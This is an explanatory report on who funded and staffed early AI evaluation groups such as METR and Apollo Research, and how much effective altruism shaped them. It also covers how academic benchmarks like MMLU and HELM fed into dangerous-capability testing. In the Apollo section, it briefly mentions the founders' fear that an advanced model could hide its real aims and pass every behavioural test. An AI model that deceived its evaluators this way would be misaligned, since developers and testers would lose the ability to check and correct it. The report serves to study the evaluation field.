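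The Audacious Project is a funding collective housed at TED. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation, Emerson Collective and MacKenzie Scott, and its other 2024 grants funded projects such as school meals in Africa and protection of the Great Barrier Reef. None of the donors METR named qualifies as EA on either count. But the collective has other members, and METR did not give each donor's share of the Canary money, so a donor with EA ties may have contributed some of it.

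The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) compares AI with aviation, finance and medicines, which now have independent safety checks. It sets a goal that, by 2027, any new AI system can go through rigorous testing before release. A donor could accept this argument without any interest in effective altruism. *Canary* also cites METR's record, including tests for OpenAI and Anthropic and software already in use at Britain's AI Safety Institute. METR had built much of that record while it depended on Tallinn, FLI and Longview, so the earlier grants may have helped it win the later one.

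SFF's largest grant to METR's team was $3,247,000 in 2023, which it recorded under the Alignment Research Center. Press tallies of SFF's support for METR leave this grant out. METR now describes the Audacious grant as its first "institutional-scale funding", which could easily mislead readers into thinking the organisation had relied on small gifts until October 2024.

SFF gave to METR again after the name change. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $548,000 for METR from Tallinn. SFF had already advanced $120,000 of this. The other $428,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if METR raised money from other donors.

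These two grants bring the known total through 2025 to about $21 million, which puts EA's share at about 19% on the broad count and 1% on the narrow one. The true shares could be higher or lower, because METR also received gifts from individuals whose amounts are not public. But small gifts can't explain the gap between 100% and 19% on the broad count. The Audacious Project accounts for nearly all of it.

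METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risks and studying how to monitor AI agents) could make good use of around $5 million in 2026, which implies a total of about $15 million. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. This money would pay for tests of autonomy and monitoring, investigations of AI incidents, and tracking whether AI has begun to improve itself.

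Donors may pay these commitments over several years. METR has not published the amount from each donor, but it names many of them. They include Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and large American foundations with no origin in EA, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. British taxpayers now support METR too, through the UK AI Security Institute. The list also includes SFF, Longview's pooled funds and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform that grew out of EA. Individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and technology founders such as Dylan Field of Figma have also given.

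Without knowing how much each funder gave, nobody outside METR can work out EA's present share. Funders in the broad count would have supplied about 82% of all the money on record since 2023 if the whole $71 million came from them, and about 4% if none of it did. The top of that range is unlikely because Pew, Packard and the British government are among the funders. The names alone can't narrow it much further, since a foundation might have given $100,000 or $20 million.

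METR does not name Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among its donors. The closest thing to support for METR in the published records is the foundation's two grants to ARC, and METR says neither paid for evaluation. METR's donor list ends with "many others", so the omission does not prove that the foundation gave nothing. But METR thanks individual donors by name, and it would be unlikely to leave out a major grant from the largest funder in AI safety. METR's funding therefore fits poorly with the idea that one foundation built the field.

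| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 | Left out, since METR says it paid for no evaluation work |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | ARC | $1,250,000 | Left out, since ARC returned it, less expenses |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $1,250,000 | Left out, since METR says it paid for no evaluation work |
| April 2023 | Tallinn and FLI, through Survival and Flourishing Fund | ARC Evals | $3,247,000 | Broad only |
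| August 2023 | Longview's Longtermism Fund | ARC Evals | $220,000 | Narrow and broad |
| October 2024 | The Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million | Neither |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | $548,000, mostly a matching pledge | Broad only |
| Six months to August 2026 | Several donors | METR | About $71 million in commitments | Split unknown |

Besides grants, METR relies on OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for access to their models and a significant amount of free use, which it would otherwise have to buy. METR has not put a dollar value on this support. It accepts no money from AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

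METR's rules on gifts from those companies' staff have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any gift that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs. This protects its independence, but it also prevents METR from accepting money from the Anthropic staff who plan to give away billions of dollars.

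### Apollo Research

Apollo Research announced itself on 29 May 2023 as an organisation that would test models for deception. Its founders feared that a sufficiently advanced model could hide its real aims and pass every behavioural test, so they planned to examine the inside of models as well. Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group, was its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations for Apollo and giving it a legal home. Apollo said in its launch post that it had enough money to begin but was still $1.4 million short for its first year.

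Open Philanthropy more than covered that gap a few weeks later. Its *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June. Good Ventures supplied the money, so its own *Apollo Research* (2023) lists the same grant, which should be counted once.

Apollo Research's own figures come from *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a funding request it posted that summer on Manifund, a charitable grants site. At first Apollo said only that its funders came from "the wider AI safety space". When someone asked for totals, it got permission from its biggest donors and reported receiving about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from everyone else. At that point, roughly 70% of its money was EA support on the narrow count and at least 90% on the broad one.

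Two of Manifund's regrantors, who choose where some of its money goes, gave another $300,000 in response to the request. One of them, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, had mentored one of Apollo's founders and disclosed this as a conflict of interest. These grants are hard to classify. The person who questioned Apollo about its totals described Manifund's programme as part of "the wider EA funding ecosystem", but the regrantors made their own choices.

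Apollo's exchange with the regrantors also shows how much it expected from a few donors. One commenter wondered why SFF and Open Philanthropy did not pay for everything. In reply to someone else, Apollo said that several funders had assumed others had already filled its whole funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. It thought it could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year. One reason it gave for growing fast was that it expected many evaluation organisations to appear that did not care about catastrophic risk. If Apollo was right, there would have been plenty of testing without EA money, but less testing for whether models deceive their developers.

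SFF's table for the second half of 2023 lists three amounts for Apollo, all from Tallinn and totalling $882,500: $490,000 through SFF, $277,169 through a sister programme called Lightspeed Grants, and $115,331 through a related company, Survival and Flourishing .Com. The $490,000 had gone out in advance, so it is almost certainly the "about $500,000" that Apollo had already mentioned. SFF recommended another $251,000 for Apollo in its 2024 round, but its 2025 list includes no grant to Apollo.

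In May 2024 Open Philanthropy followed its start-up grant with $2,178,700 for general support. Its two grants total $3,714,180, more than three times what Tallinn gave.

| Date | Donor | Amount | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | Narrow and broad |
| Summer 2023 | Two Manifund regrantors | $300,000 | Debatable |
| By summer 2023 | Various small donors | Less than $200,000 | Unknown |
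| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing Fund and related programmes | $882,500 | Broad only |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $251,000 | Broad only |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 | Narrow and broad |
| January 2026 | Investors | Not published | Investment, so outside both counts |

If the small donors gave the full $200,000, the recorded gifts total about $5.3 million. Without the Manifund money, the narrow share is about 69% and the broad share about 91%; including it raises them to about 75% and 96%. These figures cover only donations, not any income from companies that hired Apollo, so they may overstate how much the whole organisation depended on EA. Any overstatement is probably small for the first year or so, when Apollo had few results to sell.

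METR remains a nonprofit, but Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It was also setting up a team to sell tools that monitor AI agents as they write code.

Apollo's donors had known it might become a public benefit corporation. Its launch post left its legal form open, and its Manifund request described a plan to convert within a year. One commenter there hoped Apollo would stay a nonprofit instead of selling audits, and thought donations in the first few years would be "pivotal" to whether it did. Open Philanthropy's support did not prevent the change, though it may have delayed it.

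The new company raised an undisclosed amount from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, along with Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The two ways of counting EA support do not suit this money well, since an investor may worry about catastrophe and still expect a return. Philanthropists will continue to pay for part of Apollo's research and governance.

The company had an outside firm value the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed with charitable money, then bought it at that price. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, perhaps by helping to build up the field of evaluation. It could therefore make grants to other testers using money from the company's investors.

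Apollo also reserved certain board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six recommenders in the SFF round that funded ARC Evals in 2023. The broad count is useful here because, although Apollo's legal form and funding sources have changed a good deal, at least one person from the circle that funded the first evaluators now has a formal say in how it is run.

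### Newer evaluators

The same circle supports several newer testing groups. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, which studies hacking and loss of control by AI agents, and $919,000 for FAR AI, which looks for weaknesses in advanced models. It also recommended $754,000 for SecureBio, whose work includes testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and $311,000 for SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage AI risks. These organisations also do other work, so the sums are an upper limit on what SFF gave them for testing.

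All of this money, about $3.1 million, came from Tallinn. More than half was in matching pledges like METR's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced these pledges partly to bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on any one of them. Palisade could collect $928,000 of its grant only by raising money elsewhere. If the scheme works, the broad count will overstate Tallinn's influence on these groups less over time, because each SFF dollar will come with money from other donors.

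Coefficient Giving now spends much more, but its biggest recent grant for measuring AI went to Epoch AI, a research group that mainly builds benchmarks and tracks trends. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, about six times the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo.

AI developers have also contributed to a shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum backs. It dates from late 2023 and has more than $10 million. According to Longterm Wiki, one recent grant round drew over 100 proposals. Independent testers evidently wanted more money than the fund had. METR raised about seven times as much as the fund had from its own donors in half a year.

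## Where the early evaluators came from

METR took very little money from funders that grew out of effective altruism, but it hired many people who had worked for those funders or for groups they supported. The first evaluators therefore appear closer to the movement in staff histories than in grant records. How much closer depends on what counts as a link, and people who know METR well have given very different answers.

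### Fourteen people at METR

In 2026 critics on an AI safety forum complained that METR and Apollo had absorbed much of the community's talent. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, replied that only two or three of its employees had been working on technical AI safety before they joined. She later called this an overstatement and limited it to full-time roles. A commenter answered that about half the names on METR's staff page had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and listed 14 of them, including Barnes.

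Barnes used the narrow test because METR tracks this number to avoid pulling experienced researchers away from other useful work, and hiring an economist or a diplomat does not take a researcher from that work. The commenter also counted non-researchers because he or she thought many of them were at least as valuable to the community as the researchers. Neither was trying to work out where AI evaluation came from. The wider tests are more useful for that, because a former grantmaker can bring the community's ideas into a testing team without having done any research.

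The table below applies three tests to the 14 names. The first is whether the person held a job or fellowship, before METR or alongside it, at an organisation that grew out of EA. The second is whether the person had done any earlier work on AI risk, including part-time projects, student research and grantmaking. The third, which is close to Barnes's own test, is whether the person had done full-time safety research.

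| Person | Earlier work | EA organisation or fellowship | Any AI safety work | Full-time safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | DeepMind, OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chris Painter | Biotechnology, Pentagon fellowship, part-time project at OpenAI | Debatable | Yes | No |
| Ajeya Cotra | Coefficient Giving | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Daniel Filan | Berkeley doctorate, MATS | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
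| Hjalmar Wijk | Future of Humanity Institute, Center on Long-Term Risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joel Becker | Academic economics, Global Priorities Institute, Manifund | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawrence Chan | Berkeley, Redwood Research, Long-Term Future Fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Megan Kinniment | Future of Humanity Institute, Center on Long-Term Risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Student research at Harvard | No | Yes | No |
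| Sydney Von Arx | Atlas Fellowship | Yes | No | No |
| Thomas Kwa | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No | Yes | Debatable |
| Jasmine Dhaliwal | British diplomacy, Open Philanthropy | Yes | No | No |
| Kit Harris | J.P. Morgan, Longview Philanthropy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michael Chen | Stripe, Berkeley research | No | Yes | No |

Eight of the 14 (57%) pass the EA test, 12 (86%) had done some AI safety work, and three (21%) had done safety research full time. If every debatable case counts, ten pass the EA test and five had done safety research full time.

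The commenter chose these people because they had ties to AI safety, so the percentages for this group are a poor guide to METR as a whole. If the 14 were about half the staff, METR then had roughly 28 employees. At least 29% of them had held an EA job or fellowship, and at least 43% had done some AI safety work. Only about 11% had done full-time safety research. Including David Rein, whom the commenter missed and whom Barnes called the clearest example, raises that to 14%. These are minimum figures because nobody in the exchange checked the other half of the staff.

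Some of the entries are hard to classify. According to METR's biography of Ajeya Cotra, she led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024. Barnes thought it reasonable to count that as technical safety work, although it meant choosing what research to fund. METR's biography of Daniel Filan lists a management job at MATS, which has EA funding but does not describe itself as part of the movement. Painter had worked at Alvea, a vaccine company that introduced itself in 2022 as an EA project.

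Hjalmar Wijk and Megan Kinniment both worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which grew out of the effective altruism movement in Germany and Switzerland, according to their METR biographies. Both had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied existential risk and closed in 2024. Wijk left an Oxford doctorate in computer science for METR and is now its chief scientist. Barnes did not think either had held a full-time technical safety job. Both might move into the last column if research on AI strategy counted as safety research.

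Several of the 14 had also worked in security or finance. Before becoming chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, Jasmine Dhaliwal was a British diplomat who worked on missile defence and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with postings to NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to her METR biography. It also lists a biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins. Chris Painter's METR biography lists a fellowship at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, Mark Beall's former office. Beall distinguished between defence officials and effective altruists, but Painter and Dhaliwal would be hard to place in either group.

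Kit Harris traded credit derivatives at J.P. Morgan and gave away most of the income, then investigated AI and biosecurity grants at Longview. METR's biography of Harris mentions the donations, which are better evidence of commitment to effective altruist ideas than a job title would be. Most staff biographies include no such evidence.

### What staff biographies leave out

No census of AI evaluators exists, and the short biographies that testing organisations publish are a poor substitute. METR's biography of Joel Becker mentions only a background in academic economics, which would place him outside EA. AI Engineer's longer profile adds a visiting post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a university centre with close ties to EA.

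METR's biographies of other people also leave out some of their work in AI safety or effective altruism. Nikola Jurkovic's lists a Harvard degree and no earlier job, although Jurkovic had assisted on AI safety research as a student. Lawrence Chan's covers Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It omits Chan's part-time post at the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, which is listed on Chan's profile on the forum LessWrong, under the username LawrenceC.

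Emma Abele, METR's executive director in 2024, had joined as chief of staff in March 2023. METR's biography of Abele describes a background in fluid mechanics and in "education of large-scale societal challenges", which could mean EA outreach to students or a course on climate policy.

Long biographies create the opposite problem. METR's biography of Josh Jacobson, a former member of its operations staff, lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI, FAR AI and Anthropic, but also the World Bank and PepsiCo. A yes-or-no test would classify Jacobson as an effective altruist and ignore the rest of the biography.

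The commenter's list also missed people on both sides. According to her METR biography, Rebecca Baron moved from Open Philanthropy to METR's operations staff. Seraphina Nix's METR biography lists Redwood and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, and Josh Clymer's lists the Center for AI Safety. On the other side, according to their METR biographies, Rajiv Dattani, once METR's chief operating officer, had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey specialising in strategy, risk and regulation, and Mischa Spiegelmock was a software engineer who had co-founded two companies.

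Even complete career histories would not show what these people would have done without METR. The commenter thought those on the list would probably have gone to a related project, in which case the community might still have produced some kind of testing group. But Barnes hired Jurkovic straight from university and Wijk partway through a doctorate, and what people at that stage would have done is much harder to guess.

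### METR's staff in late 2026

METR's staff has changed a good deal since the exchange. METR listed 27 technical staff in late 2026, including only two of the 14, Cotra and Kinniment. Barnes, Painter and Wijk were running the organisation. At least four of the others had left. METR lists Filan and Sydney Von Arx as former staff, and MATS's newer profiles of Becker and Michael Chen list their METR jobs as past positions.

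Some of METR's newer staff come from well outside the community. According to METR's staff biographies, Tom Cunningham has a doctorate in economics, worked at Facebook and Twitter, and then at OpenAI studied how people use ChatGPT; Rafael Carvalho spent ten years in cybersecurity at start-ups and large banks; and Pip Arnott modelled data about legislation at Britain's National Archives.

The list also includes a Jason Kikta. He is probably the Jason Kikta who, according to his Institute for Security and Technology profile, spent seven years with US Cyber Command and helped found its defensive mission.

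Parv Mahajan, chief of staff to METR's president, tested AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks before joining METR. According to METR's biography, Mahajan did this work at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a laboratory with ties to the US military, and had worked on wargames before that. By then a defence-affiliated laboratory was training people in much the same kind of testing that METR did. But Mahajan had also held an Astra Fellowship at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, so this career, too, combines the defence and AI safety traditions.

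Some of the older connections remain. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had been at Redwood Research since December 2021. David Rein was an early employee of the AI company Cohere and then worked on alignment at New York University. These examples show that METR now recruits more widely, but they cover too few of the 27 to calculate a new percentage.

METR's advisers came from the same circles as its early staff. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, was a technical adviser and board member. METR says that Open Philanthropy never paid for its evaluation work, but Holden Karnofsky, one of that funder's founders, was an unpaid adviser. METR disclosed in his biography that he was married to the president of Anthropic, whose models METR tested. Christiano and Karnofsky have since left these roles.

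### Apollo's founders

Apollo Research looks more like a product of the AI safety community than METR does, even on Barnes's strict test. Apollo said at its launch that all eight of its first researchers and engineers had strong backgrounds in technical alignment research. Taken at face value, that puts Apollo at 100%, compared with 21% for METR's 14 names. But Apollo made the claim in a post that also asked for donations, and some of the eight may have done the research alongside a degree.

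Many of the founders trained in ordinary machine learning. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, studied computer science and machine learning at Tübingen and began a doctorate there in 2020. According to Hobbhahn's CV, the thesis was about making Bayesian machine learning, which tracks a model's uncertainty, fast enough for large problems. In June 2022 Hobbhahn became a part-time fellow at Epoch.

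Apollo Research's 2023 hiring post names Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer as leaders of its evaluation work, and Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as leaders of its interpretability work, with advice from Lee Sharkey. The evaluators planned to break deception down into the abilities it requires, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, and to track each ability as models improved. A security consultancy would have been unlikely to start with those abilities, so the founders' backgrounds probably affected what Apollo tested.

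Apollo Research still advertises jobs on the EA Forum but requires less of applicants. A later hiring post says they need no formal background in AI safety, and it lists roles for engineers to work on a monitoring product and for people to defend the company against attackers. This fits Apollo's change from a nonprofit to a company with a product to sell.

### The authors of an early plan for testing

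In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully. The paper set out much of the vocabulary that companies and governments later used. Judged by its authors' employers, it was mostly an industry paper, with ten of the 21 at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

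Ten of the 21 authors (48%), however, had earlier worked at or with groups concerned with existential or extreme risk. Six had worked at FHI, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI, or on joint projects with FHI. They included Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI and then moved to DeepMind. Sebastian Farquhar, another DeepMind author, had led the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other four, including Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, came from other such groups.

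The other 11 included the interpretability researcher Been Kim, DeepMind's head of information security Vijay Bolina, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Another was Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind who had published an academic article on the objections to effective altruism. The list does not show how much each person wrote, but it does suggest that people with FHI backgrounds could get company security staff and prominent academics to consider their plan.

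### Evaluation teams inside the companies

METR said in a job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, that several leading companies were building internal evaluation teams "inspired by our work". METR was trying to attract applicants, so it may overstate its influence. Companies inspired by METR could also still hire different kinds of people, and the early teams were quite mixed.

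Beth Barnes tested models at OpenAI before METR existed. According to METR's biography of Barnes, this work included checking code-writing models for misalignment before their release. The biography also mentions a period at DeepMind forecasting progress in deep learning. Barnes therefore took some of the practice of evaluation from a company to a nonprofit, the reverse of the route in METR's advertisement.

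OpenAI's first dedicated team for catastrophic risks, Preparedness, began in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Madry was known for research on adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail. That research is ordinary academic machine learning with a strong focus on security, and EA had little influence on it.

The leaders of Anthropic's early red-teaming had similarly varied backgrounds. Deep Ganguli, who led a large study of attacks on language models in 2022, had trained in computational neuroscience and worked at Stanford. For early tests of biological risk, Anthropic turned to Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that predated the EA movement. Its experts knew which missing step would hold up someone trying to make a pathogen, something a machine-learning researcher could not easily judge.

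Anthropic as a whole nevertheless drew heavily on the safety community. In the exchange about METR's staff, Barnes named 30 people at Anthropic who had earlier worked on technical AI safety, and expected to be wrong about roughly two. Of the 30, 21 had come from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine from universities or nonprofits. Barnes was defending METR against the criticism that it used up talent, and many of the 30 did no dangerous-capability testing. But the list supports the view that far more experienced safety researchers went to the companies than to METR.

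Google had two separate sources of testers. The DeepMind researchers who published a set of dangerous-capability tests in 2024 included Shevlane and Dafoe, who had come from FHI, and Mary Phuong, whose doctorate was in machine learning. Google's AI red team, in a different department, grew out of the company's existing security red team, whose members had experience breaking into computers.

### The government institutes

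The British government hired from the same communities and from its own civil service. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* claimed in 2023 that researchers affiliated with EA and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The early leaders of what became the UK AI Security Institute do not fit that description very well.

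Ian Hogarth, the first chair, was a technology investor who had warned publicly about a race to build "God-like AI". The director, Oliver Ilott, was a career civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's office. Two early research directors, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, came from Oxford, where Gal was a professor of machine learning and Summerfield was a neuroscientist. Geoffrey Irving, who became research director and later chief scientist, had led safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind.

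Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had the clearest link to EA-funded institutions. Leung had helped to start GovAI at FHI and had worked on governance at OpenAI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had six authors with an FHI background, including Leung. The first advisory board included Christiano and Bengio, but also the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. People from the AI safety community were more common in the technical posts than among those in charge of budgets, staff and security.

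The best-known dispute about an evaluator's background was over Paul Christiano, whom the US AI Safety Institute appointed head of AI safety in April 2024. METR's biography of him lists qualifications that might have appealed to the institute. He had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, and had led the research on training AI from human preferences that companies later used to make chatbots helpful. He had also founded ARC, where METR began.

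Five weeks before the announcement, VentureBeat reported a revolt inside NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. According to at least two unnamed sources it cited, some staff and scientists had threatened to resign. The objectors feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority) would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Other critics pointed to his estimate that AI development had a substantial chance of ending in disaster.

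The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, went ahead with the appointments. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the new leaders top talent, and the department said that Christiano would design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. These statements addressed doubts about competence but did less to address the complaint about objectivity, since a skilled evaluator can still choose tests that reflect a particular set of worries. The unnamed sources are weak evidence of how many people objected, as none of the objectors made the case in public.

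Christiano, who came from the AI safety community and was in charge of testing, was also one of several leaders at the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from an economic policy job at the White House. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had spent many years at NIST and had led work on its AI risk management framework.

### Training programmes and their funders

Many of the early evaluators came through a few training programmes and research centres, nearly all of them supported by Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder. FHI gave young researchers fellowships and doctoral scholarships. Open Philanthropy was one of its main donors, although FHI also held public research grants. Open Philanthropy was also a major supporter of GovAI, which became independent of Oxford in 2021. GovAI offers short research posts in AI policy, and Jide Alaga moved from one of these posts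 to METR's policy staff, according to a METR biography.

MATS pairs trainees with experienced researchers for a few months of supervised work. Hobbhahn went through it before founding Apollo, and Filan worked there as a senior research manager before joining METR. The programme trains people for all of AI safety, so counting all its graduates would greatly overstate its contribution to testing.

The Horizon fellowships led mostly to jobs outside AI evaluation. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Its article mentioned no fellows whose job was to test models. Horizon probably did more to place people in offices that could request tests than to train people to run them.

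University departments provided a less obvious route. Filan, Chan and Chen all spent time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy helped launch in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million. This route was partly EA-funded, although in a career history it looks like academic machine learning. It was that too, since Filan and Chan were doctoral students in computer science, with the same courses and examiners as everyone else.

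EA grants went to so many organizations that counting the people who had been at one soon stops being informative. Excluding OpenAI, 11 of the 14 people on the METR list had worked or studied somewhere that received EA grants. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, so including it would add Barnes and Painter and leave Jurkovic as the only exception. But Barnes went to OpenAI for a job at an AI company, and the grant does not make that job an EA fellowship.

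Training may have mattered more to the first evaluators than direct grants, because suitable people have been harder to find than money. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that METR had about 35 employees and was struggling to hire enough researchers, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said the problem was talent, not funding. A donor who wanted more testing in 2023 could have given METR a few million dollars, but training the people it hired would have had to start years earlier.

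## What academic benchmarking contributed, and who funded it

Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models took their basic form from academic benchmarking, which is older than the effective altruism movement. The US government, Google and Eric Schmidt's philanthropy helped pay for the best-known academic benchmarks of language models, and Open Philanthropy's role in them appears small. From 2023, however, Open Philanthropy spent tens of millions of dollars on a newer kind of benchmark, in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question. Most of the recorded grants from that effort went to universities.

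### How a benchmark works

An academic benchmark has a shared task and a scoring rule, and usually also held-back data and a public ranking. Its makers let everyone train on some of the examples and keep the rest for the test, because a program can memorise the examples it trains on and score well on them without being able to handle new ones. The American agencies NIST and DARPA did much to establish this way of working in speech recognition and translation.

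The yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, showed how much a public ranking could change a research field. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto got about 15% of the test photographs wrong, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Every entrant was tested on the same photographs, so researchers didn't have to rely on the Toronto group's own claims about its program. Much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

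GLUE did something similar for language in 2018. It combined nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked programs by their average score. Programs overtook its human baseline in about a year, so a harder version, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. Benchmark builders have continued to replace tests that become too easy.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark that tested models without first training them on its subjects. Earlier benchmarks had supplied a large set of practice questions. MMLU's creators, led by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, assumed that a model had already learned what it needed from the internet. They gave it at most five worked examples, followed by multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from marketing to professional law. This approach lets a tester ask a general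 model about viruses without first training it on a thousand questions about them.

Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about the same, while the largest scored 43.9%, including 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the benchmark, estimated expert performance at about 90%. It described the low scores on law and morality as especially worrying, because it considered high scores on those subjects crucial for aligning future systems with human values. This academic benchmark therefore had a safety motive two years before ARC Evals began.

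Google researchers coordinated BIG-bench, which collected more than 200 tasks from about 450 authors in 2022. Because models were trained on much of the internet, BIG-bench used a new method to keep its tasks out of training data: its files contained a unique string of characters that developers could use to find and exclude them.

Later the same year, Stanford researchers published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, which reported up to seven measures for each of 16 core sets of questions. One model might be more accurate and another less biased, so HELM could not rank models from best to worst as ImageNet did. The researchers thought this was more honest, but admitted that so many numbers could overwhelm a reader. To save money, they used 1,000 questions from each set and three random choices of worked examples, and they warned that some differences between models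 might not be statistically significant.

The HELM paper also points out that influential benchmarks tend to come from rich institutions, including the one where HELM was developed, and that "benchmark design confers power" because developers work to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. By the same reasoning, funding benchmarks also confers power.

### What dangerous-capability tests kept

Dangerous-capability tests kept the average score, which Burden describes mathematically. Let μ be one version of a task, such as a particular maze or a particular server to break into. Let ψ(μ) be the model's expected result on it, and p(μ) the share of the test that consists of that version. The average score is then:

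score = Σ p(μ) × ψ(μ)

Suppose a model breaks into 90% of easy servers and 10% of hard ones. If 80% of the servers in a test are easy, it scores 74% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). If 80% are hard, it scores 26%. A company that had promised extra safeguards for scores above 50% would have to add them after the first test but not the second, although the model is equally dangerous.

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will behave after the test, and that an average score predicts little unless the tester knows how hard the tasks were. A test can also fail when testers use it on a new kind of subject. For example, a dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. Psychologists have written since the 1950s about construct validity, the requirement that a test measure what it claims to measure. HELM used the idea too, and Open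 Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, later borrowed it from academics as a condition for grants.

Academic benchmarking also contributed human baselines, such as those for GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with more than half an hour on the web. The gap suggests that the questions require expertise that web searches can't easily replace. When OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7% on the hardest part of GPQA, the company could compare this with 69.7% for experts it had recruited. METR also compared AI with human experts in RE-Bench, which gives both the same fixed time to work on AI research problems.

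Academic benchmarking's other large contribution was software. The HELM team released its tools for anyone to extend, and the volunteer group EleutherAI had published a common program for testing language models in 2021. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect and METR's Task Standard do a similar job for more complicated tests. Such tools let a government laboratory run a university group's hacking task without rebuilding it.

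Some people also moved between the two traditions. Beth Barnes was one of dozens of co-authors on OpenAI's 2021 paper on code-writing models, which introduced a widely used programming benchmark. Sydney Von Arx, later at METR, was one of many co-authors on a 2021 report on foundation models from the Stanford research centre that built HELM.

### What the tests had to add

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to build benchmarks for agents. It pointed out that MMLU could not show whether a model could steal money, because the benchmark consisted only of questions. It defined an agent as a language model joined to a program that carries out the model's actions and returns the results. Testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in, such as a computer with a browser, and may require people for it to interact with.

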